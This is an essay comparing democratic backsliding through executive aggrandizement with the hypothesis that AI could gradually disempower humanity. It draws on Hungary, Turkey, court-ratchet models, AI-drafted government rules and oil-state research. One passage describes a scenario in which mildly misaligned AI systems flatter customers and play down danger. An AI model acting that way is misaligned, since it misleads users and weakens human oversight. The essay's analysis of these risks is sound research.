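# Limits of executive aggrandizement as a model for AI-driven gradual disempowerment

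## What executive aggrandizement and gradual disempowerment are

Executive aggrandizement is a form of democratic decline in which an elected leader weakens the limits on his power one at a time, usually by lawful means, while elections continue and the courts and legislature stay open. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis, from research on AI risks, that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone seizing power, as AI takes over the work and judgement that all three now need from people.

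Political scientists can study past cases of executive aggrandizement in countries as far apart as Turkey, Ecuador and Senegal. Gradual disempowerment has no past cases to study because it is a claim about a future that may not happen. The two look similar, and if gradual disempowerment is a version of executive aggrandizement, research on how democracies erode and how citizens stop the erosion might already apply to it. Whether it does depends on exactly what each idea claims.

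### Backsliding, and the form of it that looks legal

The political scientist Nancy Bermeo named executive aggrandizement in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). She began with a broader term, democratic backsliding, which she defined as the state-led weakening or removal of any of the political institutions that sustain an existing democracy. The definition requires a democracy that already exists and someone who holds state power, such as a president, a monarch or a general, to weaken it. The change can be fast or slow, legal or illegal. Bermeo thought the term was too broad to be useful in practice, so she divided it into six varieties.

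These forms fall roughly into pairs, in which a newer form has gained ground on an older one. In a classic coup, soldiers or other elites illegally oust the sitting executive and set no date for giving power back. Most successful coups are now what Bermeo calls promissory coups, whose leaders claim to be rescuing democracy and promise elections soon. These rose from 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards. The executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution and takes power all at once, has become rare. Bermeo counted five in the 1990s, including Alberto Fujimori's in Peru, and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Executive aggrandizement has taken its place. Crude fraud on election day has given way to strategic manipulation, where the incumbent tilts the contest well beforehand by, for example, keeping rivals off the ballot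 or packing the electoral commission.

In executive aggrandizement, a sitting executive slowly dismantles the checks on his power. He does this through a series of institutional changes that leave his opponents less able to challenge what he wants. For Bermeo, the defining feature is that every change either passes some kind of vote or is legally decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the voters. This distinguishes aggrandizement from an executive coup, even where both have the same result. Aggrandizement is harder to distinguish from electoral manipulation, and the two often occur together. Manipulation affects who wins the next election, while aggrandizement has more effect on what the incumbent can do before then.

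Turkey is an example of this pattern. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election by a wide margin and raised its share of the vote in 2007 and 2011. In 2004 his government changed the penal code so that prosecutors could pursue journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. In 2010 he won a referendum on about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the High Council of Judges directly, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Voters or their elected representatives had approved all of these measures. Many of them also hurt military and civilian elites with poor democratic credentials, which made the old order awkward to defend.

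The aggrandizer is the person or party that chooses such steps in order to gain power. Bermeo complained that her field had studied economic and institutional correlates and neglected "choices and choosers". Her own account requires someone who chooses the steps, but that person need not have bad motives. She read the policies of Ecuador's president Rafael Correa as partly defensive, since each of his three elected predecessors had lost office early, and she allowed that some people dismantle institutions in the hope of a more inclusive democracy. Formal models of backsliding, which treat it as a game between a leader and the voters, also specify the leader's goals.

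### What holds an executive back

A more precise term than "checks" is accountability, which *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) defines as the constraints that limit a government's use of power in practice, because it has to justify its actions and may face sanctions for them. Citizens impose vertical constraints through elections and political parties. Horizontal constraints come from other state institutions, such as a legislature that questions ministers, courts whose rulings the government obeys, and an ombudsman who can investigate.

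They add a third type of constraint, called diagonal, for the media and civil society. V-Dem, the research project whose expert ratings they use as data, includes publicity and protest among the means of diagonal constraint. Diagonal constraints work only when voters, courts or legislators act on what they learn, because a newspaper that exposes a minister has no power to dismiss him.

Lührmann and colleagues built their index on what institutions do in practice, because a constitution can list every check without binding anyone. The types of constraint can also change separately. In South Africa, by their figures, horizontal constraints began to improve in 1984, as the government attempted reforms from above. Diagonal constraints followed in 1990 with the release of political prisoners, and vertical constraints reached higher scores only after the 1994 elections.

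The index also doesn't record why a check is weak. A court lowers the score whether it has lost its independence or lacks the capacity to do its job. Researchers can therefore measure a loss of accountability without identifying who caused it, which makes the idea easier to apply to gradual disempowerment, where there may be no one to identify.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that an AI catastrophe does not require a takeover. Most accounts of such a catastrophe include one, in which AI systems become very capable quite suddenly, or act together against people, and defeat human institutions. They released a long version of the argument in January 2025 and a shorter one at ICML, a machine-learning conference, that July. Critics tend to attack different steps of the argument, so it helps to separate them.

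The argument's first step is that economies, cultures and states now mostly serve people, if imperfectly, for two reasons. One is explicit control, the influence people exert on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, which means that a system tends to meet people's needs when it cannot run without them. A government that depends on income tax, for example, has a reason to keep its population healthy, educated and employed even if no voter asks it to. That incentive persists without anyone defending it, as long as the government needs the tax.

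Implicit alignment is the less familiar of the two but matters more to the argument. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) connects the political half of it to theories of the state. Governments stay accountable largely because they depend on citizens for revenue, labour, military service and legitimacy, and have to offer something in return. States funded by oil rents depend on citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them.

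AI then starts to replace people, as it becomes a better or cheaper alternative for most of what these systems need, from routine work to decisions, art and even companionship. Competition spreads the replacement, even if no firm, agency or state wants to push people out. A firm that keeps people in jobs that a machine does better loses ground to a firm that doesn't, and agencies and states face a similar choice.

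Replacement weakens implicit alignment almost by definition. It also weakens explicit control, because much of that control depends on people being needed. This is clearest with strikes, since workers can still walk out but have no leverage if the employer does not need them back. The effect on voting is less clear, because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. For voting, the argument needs the further claim that the officials and systems that carry out the result will have less and less reason to follow it.

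Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make existing faults worse. Institutions already serve some ends that people would not endorse, and a more powerful optimizer will serve those ends more effectively. For example, a media company that sells attention could replace its moderately addictive products with very addictive ones.

The drift happens in the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, people first lose their wages, then their part in economic decisions. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read, watch and talk to. Until now, a culture that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, because it depended on them being alive and productive. That limit disappears once machines can make and spread culture. In the state, politicians turn to AI for advice on what to legislate, then to draft the laws, and then to tell them what the law is. *Why do we need social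 singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the end point of the scenario as an effective bureaucracy, governed by AI, with no mechanisms for democratic participation.

When problems have arisen in one of these settings, the others have often corrected them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that when economic elites captured politics, the threat of unrest could restore some balance, and that states with strong armies still needed their workers. If AI reduces people's leverage in every setting at once, these usual corrections will no longer be available. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also warn, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that a loss in one domain could speed up losses in the others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes culture and political decisions, and that cultural change then alters how people spend and vote. They think the result could be an effectively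 irreversible loss of influence for humanity as a whole.

That loss could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks while that of AI systems grows, though people might be richer than ever. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need to live. Relative disempowerment is probably harder to object to while it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper of October 2026, describes a world in which people remain numerous and prosperous, and perhaps keep formal authority, but have no effective say in where civilization goes. The paper also distinguishes how much influence people have at a given moment from how likely they are to lose it for good. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and never again have a realistic means of regaining it, so a society in which people have very little influence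 could still recover.

### A hypothesis, and a disputed one

Nobody has observed a society that lost control of itself in this way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies something smaller, "situational" disempowerment, which concerns individual people in their real use of language models. It treats the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as a more permanent, structural and pervasive condition. The two could connect if teams of people and AI whose output no longer reflects human values outcompete people working alone. Evidence that some users rely too heavily on a chatbot does not establish that connection. The concept is also still loosely defined. Even for military AI alone, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), researchers have yet to develop a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

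The objection most relevant to a comparison with aggrandizement concerns who loses. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, grants that human wages may vanish but argues that people could still receive the income. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital, which people own, and if AI systems do earn wages, people can tax them. People with money would also still decide which culture sells. Finally, the notes question why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they became helpless if they had truthful AI advisers.

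On this view, the likely result is power concentration, in which a few people keep or gain control while most lose it. The critic guesses, in notes they call very rough, that all humans losing control in a world that has solved technical alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The reasoning behind this guess is hard to dismiss, because the economic step of the argument for gradual disempowerment is incomplete without an explanation of how owners would lose their ownership.

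The critic also concedes that power could concentrate without a grab for it, because elites need only let markets, competition and cultural change run their course. For someone outside the elite, that is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. The notes also sketch a scenario in which the elite loses power too. In it, some twenty AI companies and several rival blocs compete, their systems are mildly misaligned but do not seek power, and customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down the danger. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues hold that citizens' loss of leverage does not depend on alignment, since a perfectly obedient AI replaces a worker or a soldier just as well as a misaligned one.

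Jedlička disputes a different step. In his reading, each change in the scenario's feedback loops reinforces the next, and nothing counteracts the changes. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition, because real societies argue about new technologies, form movements against them and sometimes fight over them. The notes contain a milder version of this objection, that a slow problem leaves time to understand it and respond.

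This assumes that people can tell what is happening. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* raises the opposite worry, that the decreases in control will be too subtle to detect until people have already ceded authority. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether and when people notice a slow loss of power and act on it, a question that scholars of democratic backsliding have studied for years.

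### Why compare them, and which parts to compare

Both processes are gradual, and both leave institutions formally standing. In Gultasli's interview with him, *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, the constitutional scholar Aziz Huq describes democratic erosion as proceeding "under the cover of law" while appearing to preserve constitutional continuity. Parliament would also keep meeting in the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

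The third similarity is that both processes weaken the means of reversing them, which makes them dangerous. Voters can reverse ordinary bad policy, but aggrandizement weakens the courts, media and legislatures that could reverse it, and gradual disempowerment would weaken the votes, strikes and purchases that people might use to resist it. The two may differ in degree. Bermeo, writing at the end of 2015, thought citizens could regain power as long as some electoral competition survived, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss that nobody can undo.

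A similarity this general doesn't establish much, since many slow processes weaken the means of correcting them. The aggrandizement model is useful because it has distinct components, each of which helps explain how a leader expands his power unchecked or how citizens stop him. Six of them can be compared with gradual disempowerment one by one.

- Small lawful steps. The aggrandizer avoids the single act that would give him away. Firms and ministries also adopt AI piece by piece and mostly within the law, but it is an open question whether steps add up in the same way when nobody has put them in order.
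- Weakened checks. A packed court still hears cases, and decides them differently. Does a check that people still control, but that no longer has any force behind it, fail in the same manner?
- An intending leader. Somebody in the model wants more power and picks the steps that bring it. Kulveit and colleagues put competitive pressure in his place, though AI developers, or an elected executive with AI at his disposal, might turn out to fill the role after all.
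- A visible violation. Citizens can act together against a leader when he commits a transgression, an act that breaks a limit they hold him to, and above all when he crosses a bright line, a limit so clear that everyone sees the breach and expects others to see it too. Bermeo already found that slow slides often lack a "bright spark" of this kind.
- A public that notices. People judge a loss against a baseline, the past state that they remember or take as normal, and a baseline can move.
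- Someone to blame. Voters who have had enough of an aggrandizer can try to remove him from office. If a thousand separate decisions to automate produced the loss, they would first have to work out whom to remove.

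## How small lawful steps add up

After winning Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party passed a set of budget rules that each sound reasonable. A new budget council could veto any budget that added to the national debt. Parliament had to pass a budget by 31 March each year, or the president could dissolve it and call an election. But the law gave the council no deadline for its veto, and the party had put loyalists on the council and in the presidency. If another party came to power, the council could wait to veto its budget until parliament had too little time to pass another, and the president could then call a new election in the government's first year.

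In *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism*, Kim Lane Scheppele (2013) gave this trap as an example of what she called a Frankenstate, an abusive form of rule assembled from pieces of reasonable democratic institutions. Because no single piece is objectionable, a checklist of democratic features will not detect the problem. Hungary had elections, a parliament, an ombudsman and an audit office. After his party removed the people who held several of these offices, Orbán "strengthened" the offices by giving their new occupants longer terms.

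### Rules that do harm only in combination

Scheppele (2018) later named the wider practice in *Autocratic Legalism*. Autocratic legalists win an election, then lawfully change statutes and the constitution to serve an illiberal agenda. They can answer critics of a rule by pointing to a respectable democracy that has the same one.

She uses electoral districts to illustrate why this answer misleads. American states gerrymander, with politicians drawing district boundaries to favour their own party. But each of the fifty states draws its boundaries separately, and when she wrote, they had to keep districts nearly equal in size, with some review by the courts. Germany lets the size of a district vary by up to 15 percent either side of the average, but corrects the result by allocating other seats in proportion to each party's national vote. A government can steal an election by combining American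 boundary-drawing with German variation in district size and leaving out what limits each of them at home.

A single reform can be ambiguous too. Orbán enlarged the Constitutional Court from eleven judges to fifteen, which let his party name the new ones. He also gave the court jurisdiction over complaints from individuals, so it would have many more cases and need more judges. Erdoğan had done much the same in Turkey a year earlier. Critics could not tell whether the court was gaining resources or losing its independence.

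If no single step shows the damage, someone has to decide when the total is large enough to matter. *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (Huq and Ginsburg, 2018) separates authoritarian reversion, a rapid and wholesale collapse such as a coup, from constitutional retrogression, an incremental but ultimately substantial decay in competitive elections, rights of speech and association, and the rule of law. Its test for retrogression is substantial decline in all three at roughly the same time, because each helps sustain the others. Retrogression seems to be much more common than reversion. The paper cites a count by Gero Erdmann of 53 countries that slid backwards over thirty years, only five of which went all the way from democracy to an authoritarian regime.

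Huq and Ginsburg apply the test to the New Deal, when Franklin Roosevelt expanded the federal government, broke the custom of two presidential terms and tried to pack the Supreme Court. They conclude that it does not qualify, because the government neither blocked its rivals from competing nor restricted speech. The end of Reconstruction in the American South does qualify, because Black citizens were driven out of politics and violence undermined the rule of law. They accept that some cases will remain borderline, just as no particular grain turns sand into a heap. They also think that two of the three elements (political competition, free speech and the rule of law) will rarely collapse while the third survives. If that happened often, the test would give a very late warning, because it requires damage to all three.

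### Why a step can prepare the next one

The order of the steps apparently matters in democratic backsliding. Haggard and Kaufman, in *Backsliding*, argue from sixteen countries that its incremental form has effects of its own, because executives test the limits one initiative at a time and each breach makes the next easier to pursue. Executives typically get control of the legislature first, use it to weaken the courts and the civil service, and then go after the rights of opponents and the electoral system. For example, a legislature under the executive's control can rewrite the laws on judges, so that the courts will then uphold new laws on the press.

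Legally ambiguous steps, especially popular ones, also make opposition harder because they disorient the public, which often cannot see what is happening until it is too late to respond. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021), an article on the same material, adds that such abuses divide oppositions as well. Why citizens let small violations pass is a separate problem, to do with how they coordinate. The evidence is limited in a way that is hard to avoid, because all sixteen cases are cases of backsliding. They show how early steps led to later ones where the process took hold, but they show less about how often a first step leads nowhere.

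### The ratchet

Small lawful steps may add up even without confusion about them. *Executive absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2023) presents a formal model in which a court understands exactly what the executive is doing and could stop it for good, but still lets it accumulate more and more authority.

The 2020 working paper *Executive Absolutism* models a court's response to an executive that claims some amount of authority in each round. If the court accepts the claim, that level becomes a precedent that no later court can revoke. If the court refuses, authority stays at the last accepted level permanently. The court has a preferred level for ordinary times but wants the executive to have more in a war, a natural disaster or a deep recession, and it cannot know when one will come. Refusing a claim therefore keeps the executive from having too much authority now, but may leave it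 with too little in a later emergency.

*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews this and other models and identifies the feature that drives the escalation. When the court opposes a claim, the most extreme policy it has already allowed stays in place, so each extension it accepts changes the fallback for the next decision.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Authority runs from 0 to 100, and the executive starts at 20. The court wants the executive to have 20 in ordinary times and 100 in an emergency. As in the model, the court's loss is the square of the gap between the authority it wants the executive to have and the authority the executive has. There are three rounds, all calm, and in each the court sees a one in ten chance that an emergency will follow. If the court has refused the executive's claim, the executive meets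 the emergency with only the authority it already had. If the court has accepted the claim, it can still grant the full 100 when the emergency arrives, so its loss then is zero.

| Round | Already accepted | New claim | Court's loss if it accepts | Court's expected loss if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 45 | 25² = 625 | 0 + 0.1 × 80² = 640 |
| 2 | 45 | 50 | 30² = 900 | 25² + 0.1 × 55² = 927.5 |
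| 3 | 50 | 53 | 33² = 1,089 | 30² + 0.1 × 50² = 1,150 |

The court accepts each claim because refusing would bring a slightly larger loss. If the executive had asked for 53 at the start, the court would have refused, since accepting would have meant a loss of 1,089, compared with 640 for refusing. In the first round, refusal keeps authority at 20, the level the court wants in calm times. By the third round, refusal keeps authority at 50, which already gives the court a loss of 900, so the court can no longer prevent most of the harm in the third claim.

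The example leaves out the harm that too much executive authority does in all the later rounds. In the full model, the court weighs that harm and foresees the later claims, but Howell and colleagues prove that it still gives way. The executive can always make a claim small enough that accepting it does almost no harm today, while the loss of flexibility from refusing never shrinks to zero. In every equilibrium of the basic model, the executive ends up with full authority.

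The steps in the table also get smaller, from 25 to 5 to 3. The same happens in the equilibrium that Howell and colleagues study most closely, where the executive always claims as much authority as the court will allow. For given circumstances, the more authority the executive already has, the less the court will add, because a strong executive can already cope with most emergencies. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that each breach makes the next one easier. In the model, the next step is always possible, but it gets easier only if something weakens the court between rounds, such as the arrival of loyal judges. Haggard and Kaufman describe this kind of weakening.

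Howell and colleagues tried making the court's only sanction less severe, so that a refusal blocks only claims beyond the one refused, and report that the court behaves much as before. They also let two rivals alternate in office, so that an executive might hold back for fear of giving a successor more power. That can restrain authority, but only if incumbents are at a large enough disadvantage in elections. I think the result depends most on the assumption that emergencies are possible, however rare, in which the court itself wants the executive to have full authority.

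A court that never wanted that would have more reason to stop at some point short of it.

### One public function, from advice to signature

Government rulemaking is a good test of the comparison because rules bind people much as statutes do and take a lot of skilled work to write. Governments already use AI for advice and drafting, the first two stages that Kulveit and colleagues foresee.

In May 2025 the British government announced that Consult, an AI tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes, had handled its first live consultation, for the Scottish government. The British government said the tool's themes nearly matched those officials had found, and that wider use could save about 75,000 days of work a year. Officials still decide what to do about the responses, but the summary now affects which objections they notice.

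AI can quickly go from advising officials to nearly making their decisions. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had built an AI tool to identify federal regulations for removal. According to internal slides the Post obtained, the housing department had used the tool for decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, or roughly a hundred each working day. In January 2026, ProPublica's *Government by AI?* reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Google's Gemini model and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule, though staff were still supposed to check the drafts.

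Sign-off in name only would be a further step, and these reports do not establish that any agency has taken it. But an agency could take it without anybody deciding to. Suppose that ten lawyers, each working 1,600 hours a year, produce 40 rules, spending 400 hours on each. With AI drafts, five lawyers produce 200 rules and spend 40 hours on each. Later, two lawyers sign 1,000 rules, spending just over three hours on each. A qualified person approves every rule at all three stages, so the office would always pass a checklist item on whether a human made the final decision, much as Hungary passed Scheppele's checklist.

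The fallback also shifts. A minister who rejects AI drafting at the start keeps ten lawyers who know how to write a rule, but one who objects at the last stage has only two, and by then other parts of government have come to expect a thousand rules a year. Going back would mean hiring and training people, and accepting far fewer rules in the meantime. In the model, precedent holds the fallback in place, whereas here the loss of staff and skill would do so, along with competitive pressure if other agencies and states keep their faster systems.

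This makes the ratchet looser than the court's. The minister can refuse this year and accept the next, so there is no fear of closing off an option for good. Reversal also remains legal, however difficult it becomes.

### Useful steps that nobody planned

Orbán's government also defended its changes as efficient. When it gave two party loyalists the power to send any case to any court, it said this would reduce backlogs. Automation may really reduce them, which would benefit people waiting for decisions. In this respect AI is closer to Howell's model than to the Frankenstate. Nobody in Howell's model has to deceive the court, because the authority the court grants is sometimes worth having.

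Real benefits are a problem for Huq and Ginsburg's test, though. They distinguish constitutional change that works by conferring benefits from change that removes political competition or the rights it needs. By that standard, a government could automate the writing of every rule without any retrogression, as long as elections, free speech and the rule of law remained intact. The test would count this as a loss only if it also required that the officials who answer to voters actually make the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues need something like this condition, but the definition of retrogression does not include it.

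According to Scheppele, Orbán's party spent its years in opposition hiring law firms to draft its plan in many small pieces, and the lawyers outside the party may not have understood what they were building. So a harmful sequence can have many contributors who each see only their own part. But somebody in the party saw the whole plan and chose pieces that would fit together. When a tax office and a transport department buy AI systems separately, nobody is coordinating their choices in this way.

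The lack of a planner probably makes the accumulation less reliable. The executive in Howell's model is never refused, because it claims only what the court will accept and waits for better circumstances before claiming more. Agencies acting separately have nobody to set their pace, so some will automate too much too soon, fail in public and have to retreat.

Hungary also suggests that this point has limits. Before 2010 the country let two-thirds of a single chamber amend the constitution, which made sense as a counterweight to a very powerful court. Its election law gave the winner a large bonus in seats. Then most of the rival parties collapsed, worn out and short of new leaders. The bonus and the collapse turned 53 percent of the party-list vote into 68 percent of the seats, which was enough to amend the constitution. In Scheppele's account, nobody arranged this combination in advance,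 although it took Orbán to exploit it.

American redistricting comes closer to a sequence driven by competition. In Gultasli's interview, Huq describes how Trump pressed Republican allies in Texas, Florida and then other states to redraw their districts, and how Democratic states redrew theirs in response. Very few competitive seats remain, so few change hands when voters change their minds. The Democratic states were opposing the aggrandizer and would have lost ground by holding back, as a firm or a state might if it declined to automate. However, the first step came from a president who wanted an advantage. The housing department's tool also had a political sponsor, with a declared aim of cutting regulation, so at least some steps in automating government are planned.

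## How checks are captured and how they lose their force

A government can capture a court by filling the bench with allies, who then rule in its favour. A court can also lose its force while its judges stay independent. Its rulings have less and less effect because the government no longer needs the people who would once have insisted that it comply. The two are easy to confuse from outside, since in both cases the court stays open and the government gets its way. Executive aggrandizement works mostly by capture, while gradual disempowerment would work mostly by loss of force.

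### How leaders take over the bodies that restrain them

Which institution a leader targets first depends largely on how much support he has and where he has it. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues compared fifteen countries in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*. In the most common pattern, legislative capture, a leader with a disciplined majority party uses parliament to weaken other checks on his power. This happened in India, Turkey, Serbia, Moldova, Hungary and Poland. The majority packs the courts, passes laws to control the media and civil society, and lets corrupt takeovers of media companies go unpunished. It often combines damaging measures with harmless ones in omnibus bills, which makes the damaging ones hard to spot or oppose.

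A leader without a majority can go around the legislature. When Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela, his party and its allies held about a third of the seats. He called a referendum on electing an assembly to write a new constitution, and the elections held under that constitution gave him a majority. Rafael Correa did much the same in Ecuador, although his party had no seats. Riedl and colleagues call this plebiscitary override. Neither country's constitution provided for such an assembly, so each president needed his country's supreme court to let the plan go ahead, and both courts did.

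Leaders who have neither a legislative majority nor enough popular support to win a referendum tend to rely on the powers of their own office. They rule by decree, put loyalists in charge of independent agencies and send tax inspectors after opponents. These efforts often fail if other institutions resist. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro did not control judicial appointments or the electoral authorities, and the courts and those authorities constrained him. A civil service also takes longer to capture if it has many layers, its own resources and protection against arbitrary appointments.

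In 2021 Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, dismissed the prime minister and closed parliament. The judiciary resisted, but Saied ignored its rulings, and no other body could enforce them. So a court can lose its force under an aggrandizer too, even before he controls the judges. But Saied defied the courts with the army's backing, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe how checks can lose their force without anyone defying them.

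Riedl and colleagues also describe a route with no single aggrandizer, which they call elite collusion. Rival politicians share offices and spoils, so elections continue but change little about who holds power. Voters who throw out one president may find the same people in the next one's coalition. This is probably the closest that research on backsliding comes to a check losing its force without a leader capturing it. But the colluding politicians know what they are doing and profit from it, and voters can still break the arrangement. In Guatemala in 2023, elites had banned the main opposition parties and were competing among themselves when a little-known anti-corruption candidate, Bernardo Arévalo, won the presidency.

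### What a government needs from its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that checks on governments could lose their force if governments no longer need people for taxes, security forces and the administration of law.

If AI systems do most of the work, more of a government's revenue will come from the profits they generate and less from taxes on its citizens' work. Suppose a general strike halves both what people produce and the revenue from taxes on their work. A government that gets 60 percent of its revenue from those taxes loses 30 percent of its income. One that gets 4 percent loses only 2 percent and can probably wait for the strikers to give up, even though the right to strike is the same and parliament still votes on the budget.

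Soldiers and police can restrain a government because they are people, and individuals or whole units can refuse orders. A government that badly mistreats the population it recruits them from also risks a mutiny, or forces that stand aside while others overthrow it. Riedl and colleagues report that Malawi's military declined to go along with attempted power grabs. In Brazil, a faction of the officers resisted plans for a coup after Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election. Tunisia's army did go along with a power grab, so this check has never been reliable. Automated forces would remove the choice, and automated surveillance could let a state break up protests before they grew. An ambitious leader would welcome both, but citizens would lose leverage even under a leader who wasn't seeking more power.

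Laws take effect through officials who read, apply and sometimes bend them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI systems take over much of this work, the law may become too complex for people to follow unaided. For example, a court might order a benefits agency to reopen every claim it refused because it misread the law. Today, officials read the judgment and change what they do, and a claimant's lawyer can check that they have. If an automated system decides the claims, the judges may need another AI system to check whether the agency has complied.

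Automation could also make courts stronger. An agency with thousands of clerks may take years to put a ruling into practice, and some clerks will ignore it, but one software change could apply it to every claim overnight. Whether the ruling loses force depends on who can inspect and change the system. A government could in principle solve this problem of understanding and access by keeping its systems open to the courts. It is harder to see what would replace the leverage that taxpayers and soldiers have over a government.

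### What oil states can show

Every government so far has needed its people's work, but some have come to rely much less on their taxes. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government is funded largely by rents from abroad, such as oil revenue, which few of its citizens help to produce. If citizens have leverage because their government needs them, these countries should be less democratic.

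The political scientist Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated the following model, in which *t* is the year:

Democracy(*t*) = *a* + *b*₁ Oil(*t*−5) + *b*₂ Minerals(*t*−5) + *b*₃ log Income(*t*−5) + *b*₄ Islam + *b*₅ OECD + *b*₆ Democracy(*t*−5) + year effects

Oil and Minerals are the values of fuel exports and of other mineral exports, as percentages of GDP. The model also controls for income per head, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Because it includes the democracy score from five years earlier, it estimates how much a state's score changes over that period.

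The estimate for *b*₁ was −0.035. A state whose fuel exports equaled 45 percent of GDP, roughly the level of Kuwait, would therefore score about one and a half points lower than an otherwise similar state with none. The effect was much weaker in richer countries. For a country of twenty million people that discovers a field worth $10 billion a year, the model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income per head starts at $800, but only 0.16 if it starts at $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products did not have the antidemocratic effect. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its earnings mostly go to them rather than to the government.

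Ross then tested possible explanations for the oil effect. He added a measure of each to the model and checked whether the oil effect shrank, as it should if that explanation accounted for part of the effect.

| Possible explanation | What Ross measured | Link with democracy | Change in the oil effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low taxes reduce demands for a say | Share of revenue from taxes on goods, services, income, profits and capital gains | Positive | 17% smaller |
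| Spending buys off discontent | Government consumption as a share of GDP | Negative | 7% smaller |
| A large state crowds out independent groups | Government's share of GDP | Negative | None |
| Oil pays for repression | Military spending as a share of GNP | Negative, but weak | 6% smaller |
| Oil pays for repression | Military personnel as a share of the labour force | Negative | 7% larger |

The tax result matters most for gradual disempowerment, but its support is modest. Ross estimated, using a test he considered crude, that taxes account for about a sixth of the oil effect. The link also disappeared when he measured taxes two or three years earlier instead of one, which suggested to him that people respond to a tax rise at once or not at all. If so, a slow fall in how much a government needs its taxpayers might have no matching effect. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross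 quotes, doubted the mechanism altogether, seeing little evidence that taxation in the region had ever led people to demand an account of how the money was spent.

### The dispute over the oil evidence

Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself over time. His main result might therefore reflect other lasting differences between countries with and without oil.

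In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo assembled much longer historical series to test whether countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and in many of their tests greater reliance went with more democracy.

Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, replied to such critics, who had suggested that bad government might lead countries to pump more oil and so create a misleading correlation. He pointed to studies that found bad government leads to less oil production, because companies avoid investing in badly governed places. He also cited newer work in which oil's effect on democracy remains after controlling for fixed effects, and a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found the effect negative overall.

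Ross also concluded that oil's effect on authoritarian rule emerged only after the 1970s. This may explain part of the disagreement, since a long data series includes many decades in which, by his account, oil had no effect. Many oil-producing states nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, so the timing fits the idea that oil changes politics once the government receives the revenue.

However, Ross's review supports a narrower claim than his original title suggests. Most studies find that oil helps autocracies survive. The results for existing democracies are mixed, and some studies find that oil makes them more stable.

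More recent work has not settled the dispute. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that oil harms democracy in general but substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, examined Guyana, where ExxonMobil found vast offshore deposits in 2015. Guyana is a fragile democracy that now gets over 37 percent of its government revenue from oil, so the theory should apply there if it applies anywhere. The ruling party delayed an election after losing a confidence vote in 2018, and in 2020 it refused for five months to accept defeat, but both happened before oil production was fully under way. Swenson and Schmoll instead blame a winner-take-all electoral system in an ethnically divided country, along with parties that were never strongly committed to democracy. They also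 describe consolidated democracies such as Norway as immune to the oil effect.

Guyana is good evidence that oil isn't to blame for every democratic failure in an oil state, but weaker evidence on whether citizens slowly lose leverage, because oil money has been arriving for only a few years.

### How far this carries over to AI revenue

With both oil and AI, a few workers could produce a large share of national income. But oil money often goes straight from foreign buyers to the government, while AI profits would go first to companies, many of them domestic, which the government would have to tax. Ross's tax measure doesn't separate taxes on workers from taxes on corporate profits, so a state funded mainly by taxes on automated companies could score high on the measure that he linked with more democracy. Its government would still depend on taxpayers, but they would be a small number of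 companies. Whether the owners of those companies would keep that leverage is a separate dispute.

Oil states still need people for nearly everything except revenue. They recruit soldiers, police and clerks, and they have to keep enough of them loyal. If AI replaced those people as well, evidence from oil states would understate the effect.

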